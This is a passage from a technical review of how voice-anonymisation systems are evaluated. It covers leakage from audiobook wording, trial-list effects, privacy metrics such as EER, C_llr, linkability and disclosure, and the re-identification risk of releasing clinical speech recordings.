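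The EER averaged 33.68% for women and 36.30% for men, or about 35% overall. For speaker 1673 it was 1.60%, while audio attackers working on the anonymised speech got 11% to 16%. In the challenge's test set, 6 of the 29 enrolled speakers had EERs below 20%. An analysis of individual words traced the attack's successes to recurring themes. The attack failed on speaker 7976, who used military terms in some utterances but not in many others.

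This experiment shows that the words can identify some readers, but it doesn't show that the official audio attacker used them. The two attackers often succeeded on different people, and the text attacker couldn't learn the task without BERT's earlier training on other text.

### A control that removes the voice

In *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation*, Franzreb, Das and colleagues (2026) tested an audio attacker on speech that contained nothing of the original voice. They transcribed each utterance with a speech recogniser and used a synthesiser to read the transcript in another voice, which removed the original timbre, pitch and timing. They then retrained the attacker, an ECAPA-TDNN, on this synthetic speech. Its EER was 34.8%, but it should have been about 50% if the attacker relied only on the voice.

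The researchers then replaced the recogniser's usual input, a mel spectrogram, with a sequence of speech sounds, with or without their durations. They also repeated the tests on EdAcc, a collection of spontaneous conversations between people with a wide range of English accents. The table gives the EERs.

| Test speech | Recogniser's input | Original speech | Read from a transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
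| LibriSpeech | Mel spectrogram | 0.4% | 34.8% |
| LibriSpeech | Sounds and durations | 23.7% | 34.5% |
| LibriSpeech | Sounds only | 30.4% | 32.3% |
| EdAcc | Mel spectrogram | 6.5% | 45.9% |
| EdAcc | Sounds and durations | 39.0% | 45.0% |
| EdAcc | Sounds only | 42.1% | 48.5% |
| LibriSpeech, trained on both | Mel spectrogram | 0.4% | 35.6% |
| EdAcc, trained on both | Mel spectrogram | 3.0% | 43.3% |

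On LibriSpeech, the sequence of sounds alone gave an EER of 30.4%, which is lower than many anonymisation systems get with all the audio available. Speaker 3570, who had read *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), was the easiest to recognise from the synthetic speech, with an EER of 7.9%. The BERT attacker's EER for the same speaker was 4.10%.

In these experiments, adding real durations to the sequence of sounds lowered the EER from 30.4% to 23.7%, so durations do help to identify speakers. But the input to the duration attack by Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi also recorded the words, and much of that attack's success could have come from them.

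The official 2024 attacker, whose network has half as many channels, had an EER of 48.2% on speech read from transcripts. This helps explain why the transcript-reading system from Johns Hopkins seemed almost perfect at 49.5%. The two tests used different lists of recordings, so network size may not explain the whole gap, but a stronger recogniser is evidently better at using clues from the books. Against such a recogniser, a voice anonymiser can be expected to reach an EER of at most about 35% on LibriSpeech, not 50%. Testers should therefore run the transcript control with the same recogniser and pairs they use to test the anonymisers, and compare each system with that result.

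The same effect may explain why BM3, which keeps only the transcript, protected English speakers so much less than the other speakers in the 2026 tests by Miao and colleagues. All four test sets come from audiobooks, and the attacker was trained mainly on English, which would help it recognise English words but matter less for recognising voices. A text-only attack on the four sets of transcripts would test this explanation.

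The words in EdAcc reveal much less about who is speaking than those in LibriSpeech. Part of the difference could come from a weaker attacker, since the recogniser trained on LibriSpeech also did worse on original EdAcc speech. Even after training on both collections reduced that problem, the EER on speech read from transcripts was 43.3%. Conversations are therefore a better test of voice anonymisation than audiobooks, though a topic that lasts a whole conversation can still help the attacker.

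### Whether wording counts as a leak

Wording is a distraction when comparing systems that hide only the voice, because every system has to preserve the words. Franzreb and colleagues take this view and treat reading from a transcript as perfect anonymisation. This is easy to argue for audiobooks, because the readers didn't choose the words. The vocabulary of *The Theory of the Leisure Class* links two recordings of speaker 3570 only because both come from that book, and it wouldn't help an attacker who had the same person's podcast instead.

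People's choice of words in conversation can identify them even when the topic is no help. Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested this on podcast transcripts in *SPARC*, giving each model about 200 words from an unknown speaker and 20 utterances from a known one. When both samples in every pair came from the same episode, so that a shared topic couldn't separate same-speaker from different-speaker pairs, the EER of a standard text-embedding model rose from 35.0% to 46.0%. Two large language models did better, at 32.2% and 34.5%. Some of their accuracy may reflect a speaker's role, since a host asks questions and a guest answers them. But role and topic within an episode can't explain the language models' EERs of 25% to 29% when the known and unknown speech came from different episodes.

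Other recordings give similar evidence. *Authorship Verification of Transcribed German-Language Videos* (2026) reports up to 88.3% accuracy after masking words that revealed the topic. In *Multimodal Speaker Verification as a Threat to Speaker Anonymization*, Garg, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2026) used telephone calls between strangers and took the known and unknown speech from different calls. After anonymisation, with 15 utterances on each side, an attack on automatic transcripts had an EER of 28.20%, compared with 37.59% for an audio attacker trained only on original speech. Results were similar when they controlled for the topic of the calls.

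The text attack did better only because that audio attacker was weak. After retraining on anonymised speech, the same audio recogniser reached 13.70%, and a version that pooled the utterances more effectively reached 6.96%, so for the system in this test, the voice still revealed more about identity than the text did.

Wording should therefore count in a test of whether someone can link a particular release to a name, but not in a test of how well a system hides the voice. LibriSpeech is poorly suited to both, because the books add a clue that most real attackers wouldn't have. A tester can measure the voice alone by using recordings in which everyone reads the same text. Measuring what a release would reveal requires speech in the participants' own words, with the known and unknown recordings made on different occasions.

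### When the new voice misleads the recogniser

The choice of target voices can make anonymisation look better than it is, whereas the books make it look worse. Converted speech usually contains traces of both the original speaker and the target speaker whose voice the system imitates, and a recogniser can represent the target instead of the original speaker.

In their 2025 paper on target voices, Franzreb and colleagues studied private kNN-VC, which replaces the timbre of speech and also alters its durations. The official 2024 attacker's EER was well below 50% when the system drew targets at random, but close to 50% when it drew only targets of the speaker's sex. Same-sex targets reveal the speaker's sex, so they should make the attack easier, not harder. A larger recogniser tested on the same recordings had an EER of 22.4%, so most of the apparent protection came from the official attacker's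 small network.

With random targets, a classifier given even the larger recogniser's embeddings nearly always identified the target but failed to identify the original speaker 90.4% of the time. The proposed correction adds a target classifier to the attacker's training and applies gradient reversal, which Srivastava and colleagues used to hide speakers, so that the recogniser learns to ignore the target. The classifier's weight stays at zero for the first six of ten passes through the data, then rises to 1. The table gives the average EER over three training runs, before and after the correction.

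| System | Random targets | Same-sex targets |
|---|---|---|
| Private kNN-VC, stronger setting | 19.1% → 19.4% | 17.4% → 15.9% |
| Private kNN-VC, weaker setting | 13.6% → 12.4% | 11.8% → 10.2% |
| B5 | 18.4% → 18.9% | 17.4% → 13.9% |
| kNN-VC | 6.3% → 6.5% | 5.2% → 5.0% |

The correction helped most clearly for B5 with same-sex targets, where the EER fell by 3.5 points and varied by only about half a point between runs. It made little difference with random targets. After the correction, the target classifier was wrong more than 99% of the time in nearly every case. The lower EER shows that the attack improved, but as with other adversarial training, the classifier's errors don't prove that the information about the target was gone.

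An EER that rises when the targets are restricted to the speaker's sex is therefore a warning sign. The controls are to repeat the test with a larger recogniser and to train a second one with the correction. It would also be worth training the attacker on targets of either sex and testing it on same-sex targets, a simpler remedy that Franzreb and colleagues didn't try.

### How the list of pairs changes the result

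The EER depends on which speakers are compared, even when the recogniser and anonymisation system stay the same. Suppose a threshold accepts 20% of different-speaker pairs of the same sex but no pairs of a woman and a man. If half of the different-speaker pairs are mixed-sex, the overall false acceptance rate is 10%. The attacker can then lower the threshold and reject fewer same-speaker pairs, so the EER falls.

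Franzreb and colleagues' figures suggest how large this effect can be. For private kNN-VC with same-sex targets, the larger recogniser had an EER of 22.4% on the challenge's same-sex pairs and 17.4% on a mixed list. For the weaker setting, the EERs were 17.0% and 11.8%. The lists also contained different selections of recordings, which may explain some of the gap. Systems that don't deliberately preserve a speaker's sex can still reveal it. *VoxGuard* (2025) reports that simple attacks recovered gender almost perfectly after anonymisation.

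The better trial list depends on whether the release states each participant's sex. If it does, an attacker can discard half of the candidates without any audio, and the same-sex EER shows what the voice adds. If it doesn't, mixed pairs are more realistic. Reporting both EERs shows how much of the attacker's success comes from recognising sex alone.

A list with few speakers mainly makes the result less stable. Georgiou, Franzreb and Polzehl (2025), in *On the Effect of Dataset Size and Composition for Privacy Evaluation*, repeatedly drew random groups of speakers from LibriSpeech and attacked their converted speech. With 10 speakers, the EER for one converter averaged 19.91% with a standard deviation of 7.66 points, so a single test could easily have given 12% or 28%. With 50 speakers, the average was 22.71% and the standard deviation fell to 2.20 points.

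In a larger part of LibriSpeech, going from 50 speakers to 1,000 raised the average only from 14.47% to 15.17%. With the same converter and attacker, the averages for 50 speakers in the two collections were 22.71% and 14.47%, so the choice of collection mattered far more than the number of speakers. *Optimizing the Dataset for the Privacy Evaluation of Speaker Anonymizers* (2025) likewise found that similarity among the speakers matters more than their number.

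A tester can check for this instability by recomputing the EER many times, each time leaving out randomly chosen speakers. The tester needs to leave out whole speakers rather than individual pairs, because one person's pairs tend to succeed or fail together.

### Differences between people

An average EER can also hide people who are easy to recognise. Gaznepoglu and colleagues found that speaker 84 had an EER of 62% with B4 and 73% with B5. An EER above 50% means the person's anonymised speech tends to resemble other people's enrolment speech more than their own. This gives no useful extra protection, but it raises the average. If one speaker has an EER of 5% and another 73%, the mean is 39%. The researchers propose counting anything above 50% as 50%, which would lower the mean in this example to 27.5%.

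The speakers who are easiest to re-identify mostly change with the test conditions, so a data holder could not simply leave out a fixed group. In *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026) tested 4,949 speakers from Common Voice in 18 configurations, which combined B3 or B5 with one of three attackers and one, three or five recordings per person. For each configuration, they listed roughly the quarter of speakers who were easiest to link. Only five people were on all 18 lists, while 4,300 were on at least one.

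Vulnerability wasn't random, though. Of the speakers on at least one list, about 39% were on both when only the attacker changed, and about 29% when only the anonymisation system changed. The expected share for two random quarters of the speakers would be 14%. Common Voice volunteers read short, unrelated sentences, so they can't be identified by the book they are reading. This may be one reason why so few were vulnerable to everything, unlike speaker 1673.

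### Differences between groups

*Voice Anonymization for All* (2024) compared speakers by sex and dialect and found significant differences in how well they were protected. These differences grew as the attacker became stronger. Such comparisons are hard to interpret if the groups differ in size or the attacker has trained mostly on one of them.

*VoxAnon* balances gender, age, accent and pitch in both the training and test speech to try to remove these causes. It uses 1,000 training speakers, 100 enrolled speakers and 50 test speakers, all from VoxCeleb. Each person's known and unknown recordings come from different videos, chosen to differ as much as possible in content. This reduces clues from shared vocabulary, rooms and microphones. *VoxAnon* tests four attackers on original speech and on the output of B3, B4 and B5, for a total of 16 attack scenarios.

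Accent made the most consistent difference. Speakers with US accents were the easiest to recognise in 10 of the 12 scenarios with anonymised speech. Against B4, one attacker had an EER of 14.55% for US accents and 26.63% for English ones. Sex showed no comparable pattern, as women were easier to recognise in seven scenarios and men in four, with one tie. The large gap between women and men in the 2024 challenge data may therefore come from those particular readers.

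The accent result also needs caution, because each accent has only 12 or 13 test speakers. The same people appear in every scenario, so agreement across 10 of the scenarios is weaker evidence than it seems. *VoxAnon* also compares balanced and unbalanced test sets, and finds that the group with fewer speakers can change from easiest to hardest to recognise. But the unbalanced sets contain different people, which could produce the same change. Drawing several test sets of each kind would help show whether the change comes from the balance between groups or from the choice of speakers.

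Another useful control is to compute two EERs for each group, one comparing its members only with each other and one comparing them with everybody. Franzreb and colleagues did this for accents in EdAcc, using speech read from transcripts, so only the words could differ. Irish, American and Jamaican speakers had EERs of about 42% against everybody but more than 47% within their own group. Their vocabulary seems to have identified their group more than the individual speaker, though some groups had as few as three speakers. *VoxAnon* compares each test recording with all 100 enrolled speakers, so its lower EERs for US accents could also come partly from identifying the group rather than the individual.

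## Turning error rates into a statement of privacy risk

A patient's chance of being identified depends on how many people the attacker has to choose from, how confident the attacker can be in a match, how many recordings of the patient exist, and whether that patient is easier to recognise than most. The equal error rate (EER) doesn't account for any of these factors, so an EER of 20%, even from a well-run test, does not mean that the patient has a 20% or an 80% chance of being identified.

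### One speaker among 1,000 candidates

Suppose an attacker has one anonymised recording and named speech from 1,000 people, one of whom made the recording. The recogniser has an EER of 5%, and the attacker accepts every candidate who scores above the EER threshold. The true speaker passes 95% of the time. So do 5% of the other 999 people, or about 50 of them. The chance that a given match is right is therefore about

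0.95 / (0.95 + 999 × 0.05) = 0.019

or 2%. Passing the threshold multiplies the odds on a candidate by 19 (0.95 divided by 0.05), but those odds started at 1 to 999.

The 2% doesn't mean that the speaker is safe, because this attacker ignores most of the information in the scores, treating a candidate who barely passes the same as one who scores far above everybody else. How much better an attacker could do depends on how the scores are distributed, which can't be determined from the EER. If, for illustration, same-speaker and different-speaker scores both follow normal distributions of equal width, an EER of 5% puts their averages 3.29 standard deviations apart, and the other figures can be calculated from that distance.

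| Attacker's method | Finds the true speaker | Wrong people named, on average | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone above the EER threshold | 95% | 50 | 2% |
| Use a threshold that 1 in 1,000 wrong candidates pass | 58% | 1.0 | 37% |
| Use a threshold that 1 in 10,000 wrong candidates pass | 33% | 0.1 | 77% |
| Name only the highest scorer | 52% | 0.48 | 52% |
| Name only the highest scorer, using two recordings | 91% | 0.09 | 91% |

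With the same recogniser and a single recording, ranking the candidates raises the share of correct matches from 2% to about half. The last row assumes that chance variation in the two recordings is independent, so averaging their scores reduces it by a factor of √2. On the same assumption, four recordings would give 99.9%. In practice, extra recordings help less, because two people who sound alike tend to do so in every recording. Ranking also works only if the true speaker is on the list, while a strict threshold gives some protection against naming the wrong person.

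Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart (2021), in *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?*, separate the recogniser's contribution from that of the population. Let π be the share of pairs that come from the same speaker. If the scores are well calibrated and the user chooses the best threshold for that π, the total error rate is at most

min(π, 1 − π, EER)

In the example, π is 0.001, so an attacker who rejected everybody would be wrong about only 0.1% of pairs, compared with 5% at the EER threshold. To make the fewest errors, the attacker should accept a score only if its likelihood ratio, meaning how many times as likely it is for a same-speaker pair as for a different-speaker pair, is at least (1 − π)/π = 999. With the normal distributions above, a ratio of 999 falls close to the threshold that 1 in 10,000 wrong candidates pass.

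The total error rate can reach the EER only at the value of π that is hardest for the attacker. Nautsch, Patino and colleagues (2020) therefore argue in *The Privacy ZEBRA* that the EER reflects an attacker's worst decision policy and makes protection look better than it is. A sensible attacker would indeed rarely use the EER threshold, but it doesn't follow that the voice reveals more than the EER indicates, because a low total error rate at π = 0.001 mostly reflects how easy it is to reject strangers.

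### Similar EERs, different risks

Real attacks can have almost the same EER but differ greatly at strict thresholds. *VoxGuard* tested speech anonymised by B5, using a recogniser fine-tuned on anonymised speech. Each person had 30 enrolment recordings. One attack averaged the embeddings of these recordings, and the other compared the trial with each embedding and kept the highest similarity. The averaging attack had an EER of 36.3%, and the other had 35.1%. At a threshold that only 0.01% of different-speaker pairs passed, the averaging attack accepted 0.18% of same-speaker pairs and the other accepted 18.8%. In a search of 1,000 people that included the speaker, about 2% of the averaging attack's matches at this threshold would be right, compared with 65% of the other's.

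These figures are less precise than they look. Half of the 100,000 test pairs were from different speakers, and 0.01% of that half is only five pairs. The highest similarity may also come from an enrolment recording made in the same session as the trial, in which case the shared room or microphone could have raised it.

The risk also varies so much between people that an average describes few of them. Dufour and colleagues tried to link each of their 4,949 speakers 55 times, against lists of 21 to 22,024 people. With one anonymised recording, most speakers were almost never linked, but a sizeable group were linked nearly every time. With five recordings, most were linked in all 55 attempts.

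### Measuring the attacker's confidence

The log-likelihood-ratio cost, C_llr, takes account of how strongly each score favours a match. If LR is the likelihood ratio that the attacker assigns to a pair, then

C_llr = ½ [ mean of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-speaker pairs + mean of log₂(1 + LR) over different-speaker pairs ]

An attacker who learns nothing gives every pair a likelihood ratio of 1, and the penalty is 1 bit. For a same-speaker pair, a ratio of 19 incurs a penalty of only 0.07 bits, but a confidently wrong ratio of 1/19 incurs 4.3 bits. Raw similarity scores aren't likelihood ratios, and a poor conversion can make a recogniser look harmless when it threatens privacy. Testers therefore often use C_llr^min, the lowest penalty that any conversion can achieve without changing the order of the scores. It is 0 when the scores separate the two groups perfectly and 1 when they carry no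 useful information.

Maouche, Srivastava and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparative Study of Speech Anonymization Metrics*, constructed three sets of eight pairs that differed only in which of the three highest scores came from same-speaker pairs. The EER was 25% for all three sets, while C_llr^min ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. The EER therefore did not reflect differences among the highest scores, which matter most to an attacker who wants to be sure.

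Both measures assume that a higher score makes a match more likely, and anonymisation can break this assumption. Suppose a system gives each of Ana's recordings one of two very different voices at random, and gives all of Ben's a voice halfway between them. Two recordings of Ana are then either very similar or very different, while a recording of Ana and one of Ben always get a middling score. No single threshold sorts these pairs well, but an attacker who knows the pattern can. Maouche and colleagues therefore recommend a linkability measure, D_sys, that looks at each score separately:

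D(s) = max(0, p(same speaker | s) − p(different speakers | s))

D_sys = mean of D(s) over same-speaker pairs

If the two kinds of pair are equally common, a likelihood ratio of 19 means their probabilities at that score are 95% and 5%, so D(s) is 0.90. In a simulation of the pattern above, D_sys was 0.99, meaning almost no privacy, while C_llr^min was 0.81, which suggests fairly good privacy. Systems that switch between methods at random, as T8-5 does, might produce similar patterns.

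The theoretical advantage did not show up in 2020, when Maouche and colleagues compared the three measures on real speech. All three gave similar results across 72 combinations of anonymisation method, target voice, attacker and scoring method. D_sys also depends on how common same-speaker pairs are assumed to be. If only 1 in 1,000 pairs is a match, D(s) stays at zero until the likelihood ratio exceeds 999. Nautsch and colleagues object that D_sys ignores evidence that rules a candidate out, which also helps an attacker.

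The ZEBRA framework measures both the average disclosure and the strongest evidence from any single comparison. For women in LibriSpeech, the 2020 x-vector baseline reduced the average from 0.58 bits to 0.11, on a scale where 0.72 is total disclosure. The largest likelihood ratio, for or against a match, fell from about 9,500 to about 190. A ratio of 190 in favour of the right person on a list of 1,000 would raise the attacker's confidence from 0.1% to 16%. The average therefore makes the baseline look safer than it is for the most exposed speaker, although a maximum based on one comparison is an unreliable estimate.

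### Two tests based on European guidance

A 2014 opinion by the Article 29 Working Party, the European Union's data-protection advisers, gives three criteria for anonymous data. Nobody should be able to single out one person's record, link records of the same person, or infer further information about them. Vauquier and colleagues developed ways to measure the first two, and the French data-protection authority, CNIL, validated the framework. They set no universal pass mark, since the acceptable risk depends on the use, and they leave inference and the spoken words for later work.

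Their linkability test has the same name as D_sys but measures something else. The attacker compares an anonymised embedding x_i with the enrolment embeddings e of N candidates and succeeds if the true speaker, i, has the highest similarity:

linkability = Pr[ sim(x_i, e_i) > sim(x_i, e_j) for every other candidate j ]

An attacker who guesses at random among N candidates has a 1/N chance of picking the right speaker. Against the challenge's x-vector baseline, the semi-informed attacker with one recording succeeded 77% of the time among 20 candidates and 21% of the time among 10,000, which is 2,100 times the rate expected from guessing. On unaltered speech, the attacker succeeded 35% of the time among 10,000 candidates, so anonymisation reduced the risk at that size by less than half.

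Vauquier and colleagues criticise the EER for staying at roughly 10% to 20% as the list grew. The EER is calculated from error rates per pair, which don't change when more speakers of the same kind are added. Vauquier and colleagues also found that the EER changed little when the attacker pooled recordings, even though linkability rose as high as 96%. But pooling sharply lowered the EER for B3 in the tests by Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi. An EER can reflect the effect of repeated recordings only if the tester pools them before computing it.

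The singling-out test asks whether the attacker can find a rule that picks out exactly one person in the dataset. The rule is a threshold on similarity to a known speaker's voice, set so that one person is expected to pass. Picking out the wrong person also counts, because the criterion concerns isolating a record rather than naming it. If each of N people passes independently with probability w, the chance that exactly one passes is

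N · w · (1 − w)^(N−1)

A random rule's success rate is highest at w = 1/N, where it approaches 37% for large N. Only the excess over 37% is therefore evidence of a leak.

A result near 37% is also weak evidence of safety. With one recording per person, the singling-out result for unaltered speech was only 38% in the largest datasets, although the voices were still highly recognisable by the linkability measure. The test becomes more sensitive with more speech. When Vauquier and colleagues pooled recordings, the semi-informed attacker's result on anonymised speech rose as high as 99%.

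Other information about a speaker can shorten the list of candidates before the attacker compares any voices. *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy* gave Common Voice speakers fictional addresses that matched census figures for Rutland, a small English county. Knowing a speaker's neighbourhood, and that the speaker lived alone, reduced 12,800 candidates to an average of 24. The semi-informed attacker's success rate at singling out speakers rose from 38% to 72%. A random rule would still have achieved only about 38% in groups of that size, so the voice supplied most of the gain once the list was short. Singling out succeeded more often than with voice alone even when the attacker knew the locations of 10% of speakers.

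### Disclosure in bits

Bäckström and colleagues proposed similarity rank disclosure, which uses the true speaker's position in the attacker's ranking. For each recording, the tester ranks N reference speakers by similarity and notes the true speaker's rank, k. If p_k is the share of recordings with the true speaker at rank k, then

disclosure at rank k = log₂(N × p_k)

The published formula has a sign reversed, but the results match the version given here. A flat distribution gives 0 bits at every rank. If the true speaker always came first among 40 people, the disclosure would be log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits.

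The method needs only a way of ranking people, so it can compare very different cues. Bäckström and colleagues found an average disclosure of 0.99 bits from pitch and 0.66 from linguistic style. But linguistic style put the right person first slightly more often, so the order of the two depends on which statistic matters more to the reader. When the researchers modelled each person separately, they found some who seemed perfectly identifiable from any of the cues. Those results need checking, because the models had little data per person, as few as five samples for linguistic style.

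*Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues, 2026) applied the measure to the seven systems from the attacker challenge. Two of them, T8-5 and T10-2, had almost identical EERs of 40.9% and 40.8%, but the retrained attacker ranked the right person first among 40 for 4.6% of T8-5's recordings and 69.4% of T10-2's. These rates correspond to disclosures of 0.9 and 4.8 bits.

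Most of the contrast probably comes from the recordings rather than the measure. Chandra and colleagues suspect that T10-2's enrolment speech was never properly anonymised, which would create a mismatch with the trials and inflate the official EER. Their own test removed that mismatch by pooling the enrolment and trial recordings and splitting them again. An EER computed on the new split might well have revealed T10-2's weakness too. The low figure for T8-5 has the opposite problem, since it comes from the official type of recogniser, and stronger attackers later did much better against that system.

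The "maximum disclosure" in these results is the disclosure at the most informative rank, averaged over everybody, so it can also mislead readers who take it to describe the worst-off individual. For six of the seven systems, it is just another measure of how often the right person came first.

Local information disclosure measures, in bits, how much privacy is lost from an individual recording. Šterns, Drossos and colleagues (2026), in *Goodbye Equal Error Rate, Hello Local Information Disclosure*, calculate it by converting the recording's similarity scores into the attacker's confidence that each enrolled person is the speaker. They found that some of the 2024 challenge's leading systems, with EERs of about 48%, still disclosed up to 1 bit from a single recording.

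One bit of disclosed information doubles the attacker's chance of being right, from 3.4% to 6.9% with 29 candidates and from 0.1% to 0.2% with 1,000. That is far from identifying anyone, but independent bits from repeated recordings add up. If ten recordings each disclosed 1 independent bit about the same person, together they would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, turning odds of 1 to 999 into roughly even odds.

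This calculation is pessimistic, since 1 bit was the worst case and most recordings presumably disclose less. Clues from one person's recordings also overlap. The largest value among many recordings will be above zero partly by chance. A tester could estimate how much is due to chance by shuffling the speaker labels, repeating the whole calculation and looking at the new maximum.

### The case for keeping the EER

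Many researchers who propose these measures want the EER to no longer be the main measure. Šterns, Bäckström and colleagues (2026), in *Linkage-Based Adversarial Framework for Voice Privacy Evaluation*, call it an authentication metric that fails to capture an attacker's confidence in a specific identity. They recommend separating the attack from the measure, so that anyone with the same-speaker and different-speaker scores can compute new measures later. This is a good idea, but for the ranking measures, researchers would also need to publish which recording and candidate each score belongs to.

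The equal error rate (EER) still has practical advantages. It is one number with a simple definition, and a tester can compute it without deciding how many candidates an attacker would have or how likely the speaker is to be among them. Those assumptions would differ between a hospital and a phone company, so a benchmark can't choose them for both. Brümmer and colleagues treat the EER as a description of the recogniser's accuracy, which users combine with information about their own population.

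The EER also gives the field a common record of results. *Introducing the VoicePrivacy Initiative* (2020) specified C_llr and C_llr^min alongside the EER, but *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* notes that every edition of the main challenge had used the EER, and the 2026 edition kept it. However, comparing results from different years still requires running the old systems against the new attacker.

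The EER is also more stable than measures of rare events. In the 2024 test, 0.01% of the different-speaker pairs is about two pairs, so a ranking of systems at that threshold would depend on about two comparisons. Measuring performance at strict thresholds requires a much larger test set than the standard benchmark provides.

Evidence is mixed on how often the choice of measure changes the ranking. In *VoxTubeS* (2026), one system outperformed its main competitors on both EER (38.02%) and linkability among 1,000 speakers with 30 recordings each. *Beyond EER* (2026), which used more than 3.4 million verification pairs, found that no system was best on every measure of privacy and usefulness.

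The formal guarantee that Ngong and colleagues derive limits the whole trade-off between the two error rates, so it covers strict thresholds as well as the EER. At μ = 1, an attacker who accepts 0.01% of different-speaker pairs can accept at most 0.33% of same-speaker pairs. This limit holds only if the proof's assumptions do, and the EERs they measured cast doubt on those assumptions.

None of the alternatives to the EER makes up for a weak attacker, which makes anonymisation look too effective on measures of linkability and disclosure as well. If a tester has time for only one improvement, a stronger recogniser usually helps more than a new measure. The EER is then a reasonable way to compare systems, and a low EER is enough to reject a system that is supposed to hide identity, but a high EER can't justify a release on its own.

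### Choosing a measure

A usable statement of risk specifies the attacker, the number of candidates and the amount of speech. For the x-vector baseline, it could read: "Given one recording and a list of 10,000 people that includes the speaker, an attacker who has the system and retrains on its output names the right person 21% of the time." The table shows which measure suits each purpose.

| Question | Measure | What the tester must choose |
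|---|---|---|
| Which of two systems hides voices better from the same attacker? | EER, with C_llr^min as a check | Recogniser and list of pairs |
| Could an attacker exploit scores that a single threshold can't separate? | D_sys | Share of same-speaker pairs |
| How often would an attacker pick the right person from a list? | Vauquier and colleagues' linkability | Number of candidates and recordings |
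| If the attacker names someone, how likely is the name to be right? | Both acceptance rates at a strict threshold, combined with the size of the list | Threshold, number of candidates, and chance that the speaker is listed |
| Can someone isolate one person's record? | Singling out, compared with its chance level | Size of the dataset, amount of speech, and other known facts |
| Which cue reveals most about identity? | Similarity rank disclosure | Reference speakers |
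| How much can a single recording reveal? | Local information disclosure | Candidates and method of calibration |
| Which people are least protected? | Linkability for each speaker separately | Enough recordings of every person |

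## Estimating the risk of releasing a real set of recordings

A hospital that wants to share its patients' recordings has to estimate how likely someone is to identify the speakers. In *Reidentification of Participants in Shared Clinical Data Sets*, Wiepert, Malin and colleagues (2024) simulated this attack on recordings without names, dates or other metadata. They left the voices unaltered because the sound that identifies a speaker also contains the subtle abnormalities doctors listen for.

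### The attack and its threshold

The attacker has named recordings, perhaps from YouTube, and tries to identify as many people in the release as possible. No dataset had both clinical and web recordings of the same people, so the researchers first used VoxCeleb's celebrity recordings for both the named set and the release. Each run had a set of known speakers, a set of unknown speakers and five people in both. The attacker had one recording of each unknown speaker, computed embeddings with an existing ECAPA-TDNN model and scored every pair with PLDA.

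With millions of pairs, the equal error rate (EER) threshold would produce far too many false matches. The researchers instead chose the threshold θ that minimises a detection cost:

cost(θ) = C_miss · π · P_miss(θ) + C_fa · (1 − π) · P_fa(θ)

Here π is the expected share of same-speaker pairs, and the two C values are the costs of missing a true match and accepting a false one. The strict setting was C_miss = 0.1, C_fa = 10 and π = 0.001. If the scores were well-calibrated likelihood ratios, the best rule would be to accept a pair only above

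C_fa (1 − π) / (C_miss π) = 99,900

This threshold is 100 times the one that gives the fewest errors at the same π, so the attacker misses more people but can trust each match more.

### More comparisons, more false matches

The researchers compared up to 7,205 known speakers with 163 unknown ones, and 6,000 known speakers with up to 1,000 unknown ones. At around 100,000 comparisons, there were 0.02 false matches for every true one. The ratio was close to 1 at 3 million comparisons and 1.41 at 6 million.

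The average false acceptance rate was 4.152 × 10⁻⁷, or about one false match per 2.4 million comparisons. At 6 million comparisons, this predicts

6,000,000 × 4.152 × 10⁻⁷ = 2.5

false matches, reasonably close to the observed average of 2.84. The rate varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation larger than the average, so it is only a rough guide for any one release.

Dividing 2.84 by 1.41 gives about two true matches, the same number as in the smallest test. The attacker therefore found about two of the five people however large the search was, but the reliability of a match fell from about 98% to 41% as the search grew.

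Knowing that exactly five people overlapped barely helped the attacker. When the attacker kept only the five best matches, the ratio at 6 million comparisons was still 1.24, because some false matches scored higher than true ones.

The researchers also tested full overlap, where every unknown speaker was on the attacker's list. The ratio then rose only from 0.0008 to 0.008, so fewer than 1 in 100 matches were wrong even in the largest search.

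### Is the practical risk low?

Wiepert and colleagues conclude that the practical risk is low if the search is large enough. But a patient with speech online was as likely to be found in the largest search as in the smallest. In the largest search, the attacker got about five names, two of them right. Someone could check a list that short by listening to the recordings or looking up each person's age and health, though the study didn't test this.

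The fall in reliability also depends on keeping the overlap at five people. Suppose the attacker knows K people, the release contains U people, and a share q of those in the release are on the attacker's list. If f is the false acceptance rate and r the share of listed people whom the attacker finds, then

false matches / true matches = f·K·U / (r·q·U) = f·K / (r·q)

The size of the release cancels out of the ratio. In the tests with 6,000 known speakers, q fell from 5 in 150 to 5 in 1,000 as the release grew. If q had stayed at 5 in 150, about 33 of the 1,000 people would have been on the list and the attacker would have found about 13 of them, giving a ratio of roughly 0.2 instead of 1.41.

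This weakens the paper's advice to reduce risk by releasing a larger dataset. Adding patients makes matches less reliable only if the new patients are less likely to be on the attacker's list. The researchers cite the full-overlap case to argue that reliability could fall even if the overlap grew with the release. But with q = 1 and r = 0.4, the formula predicts ratios of 0.001 for 1,000 known speakers and 0.006 for 6,000, close to the observed range, so the longer list of known speakers is enough to explain most of that rise.

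The test probably exaggerates the risk, because the ECAPA-TDNN had already trained on most of the VoxCeleb recordings, including those of people who were supposed to be unknown. It would probably separate strangers less well. The researchers also ran a small test on speakers the network had not seen, and they expect the true risk to lie between the two sets of results.

Several other things could make a real attack more successful than the simulation:

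- **More speech.** The attacker had one recording per unknown person. When Vauquier and colleagues pooled several unaltered recordings of each person, the attacker's success at linking them rose as high as 95%.
- **A better recogniser.** Newer networks make far fewer errors than ECAPA-TDNN on the standard tests. For conversations, Garg and colleagues found that adding prosody and word choice to the voice embedding improved recognition further.
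- **Metadata.** Age, sex, region or diagnosis can rule out candidates. Wiepert and colleagues estimate that comparing men only with men cuts the number of comparisons by 75%, but searching for the women too makes the saving 50%. The number of false matches probably falls by less, since a recogniser seldom confuses a man with a woman.
- **Knowing who took part.** If a patient mentions the study on social media, the attacker has one person to look for. Comparing that person with 1,000 records would produce about 0.0004 false matches at the strict threshold. The attacker could then afford a much looser threshold, which would also make the patient easier to find.

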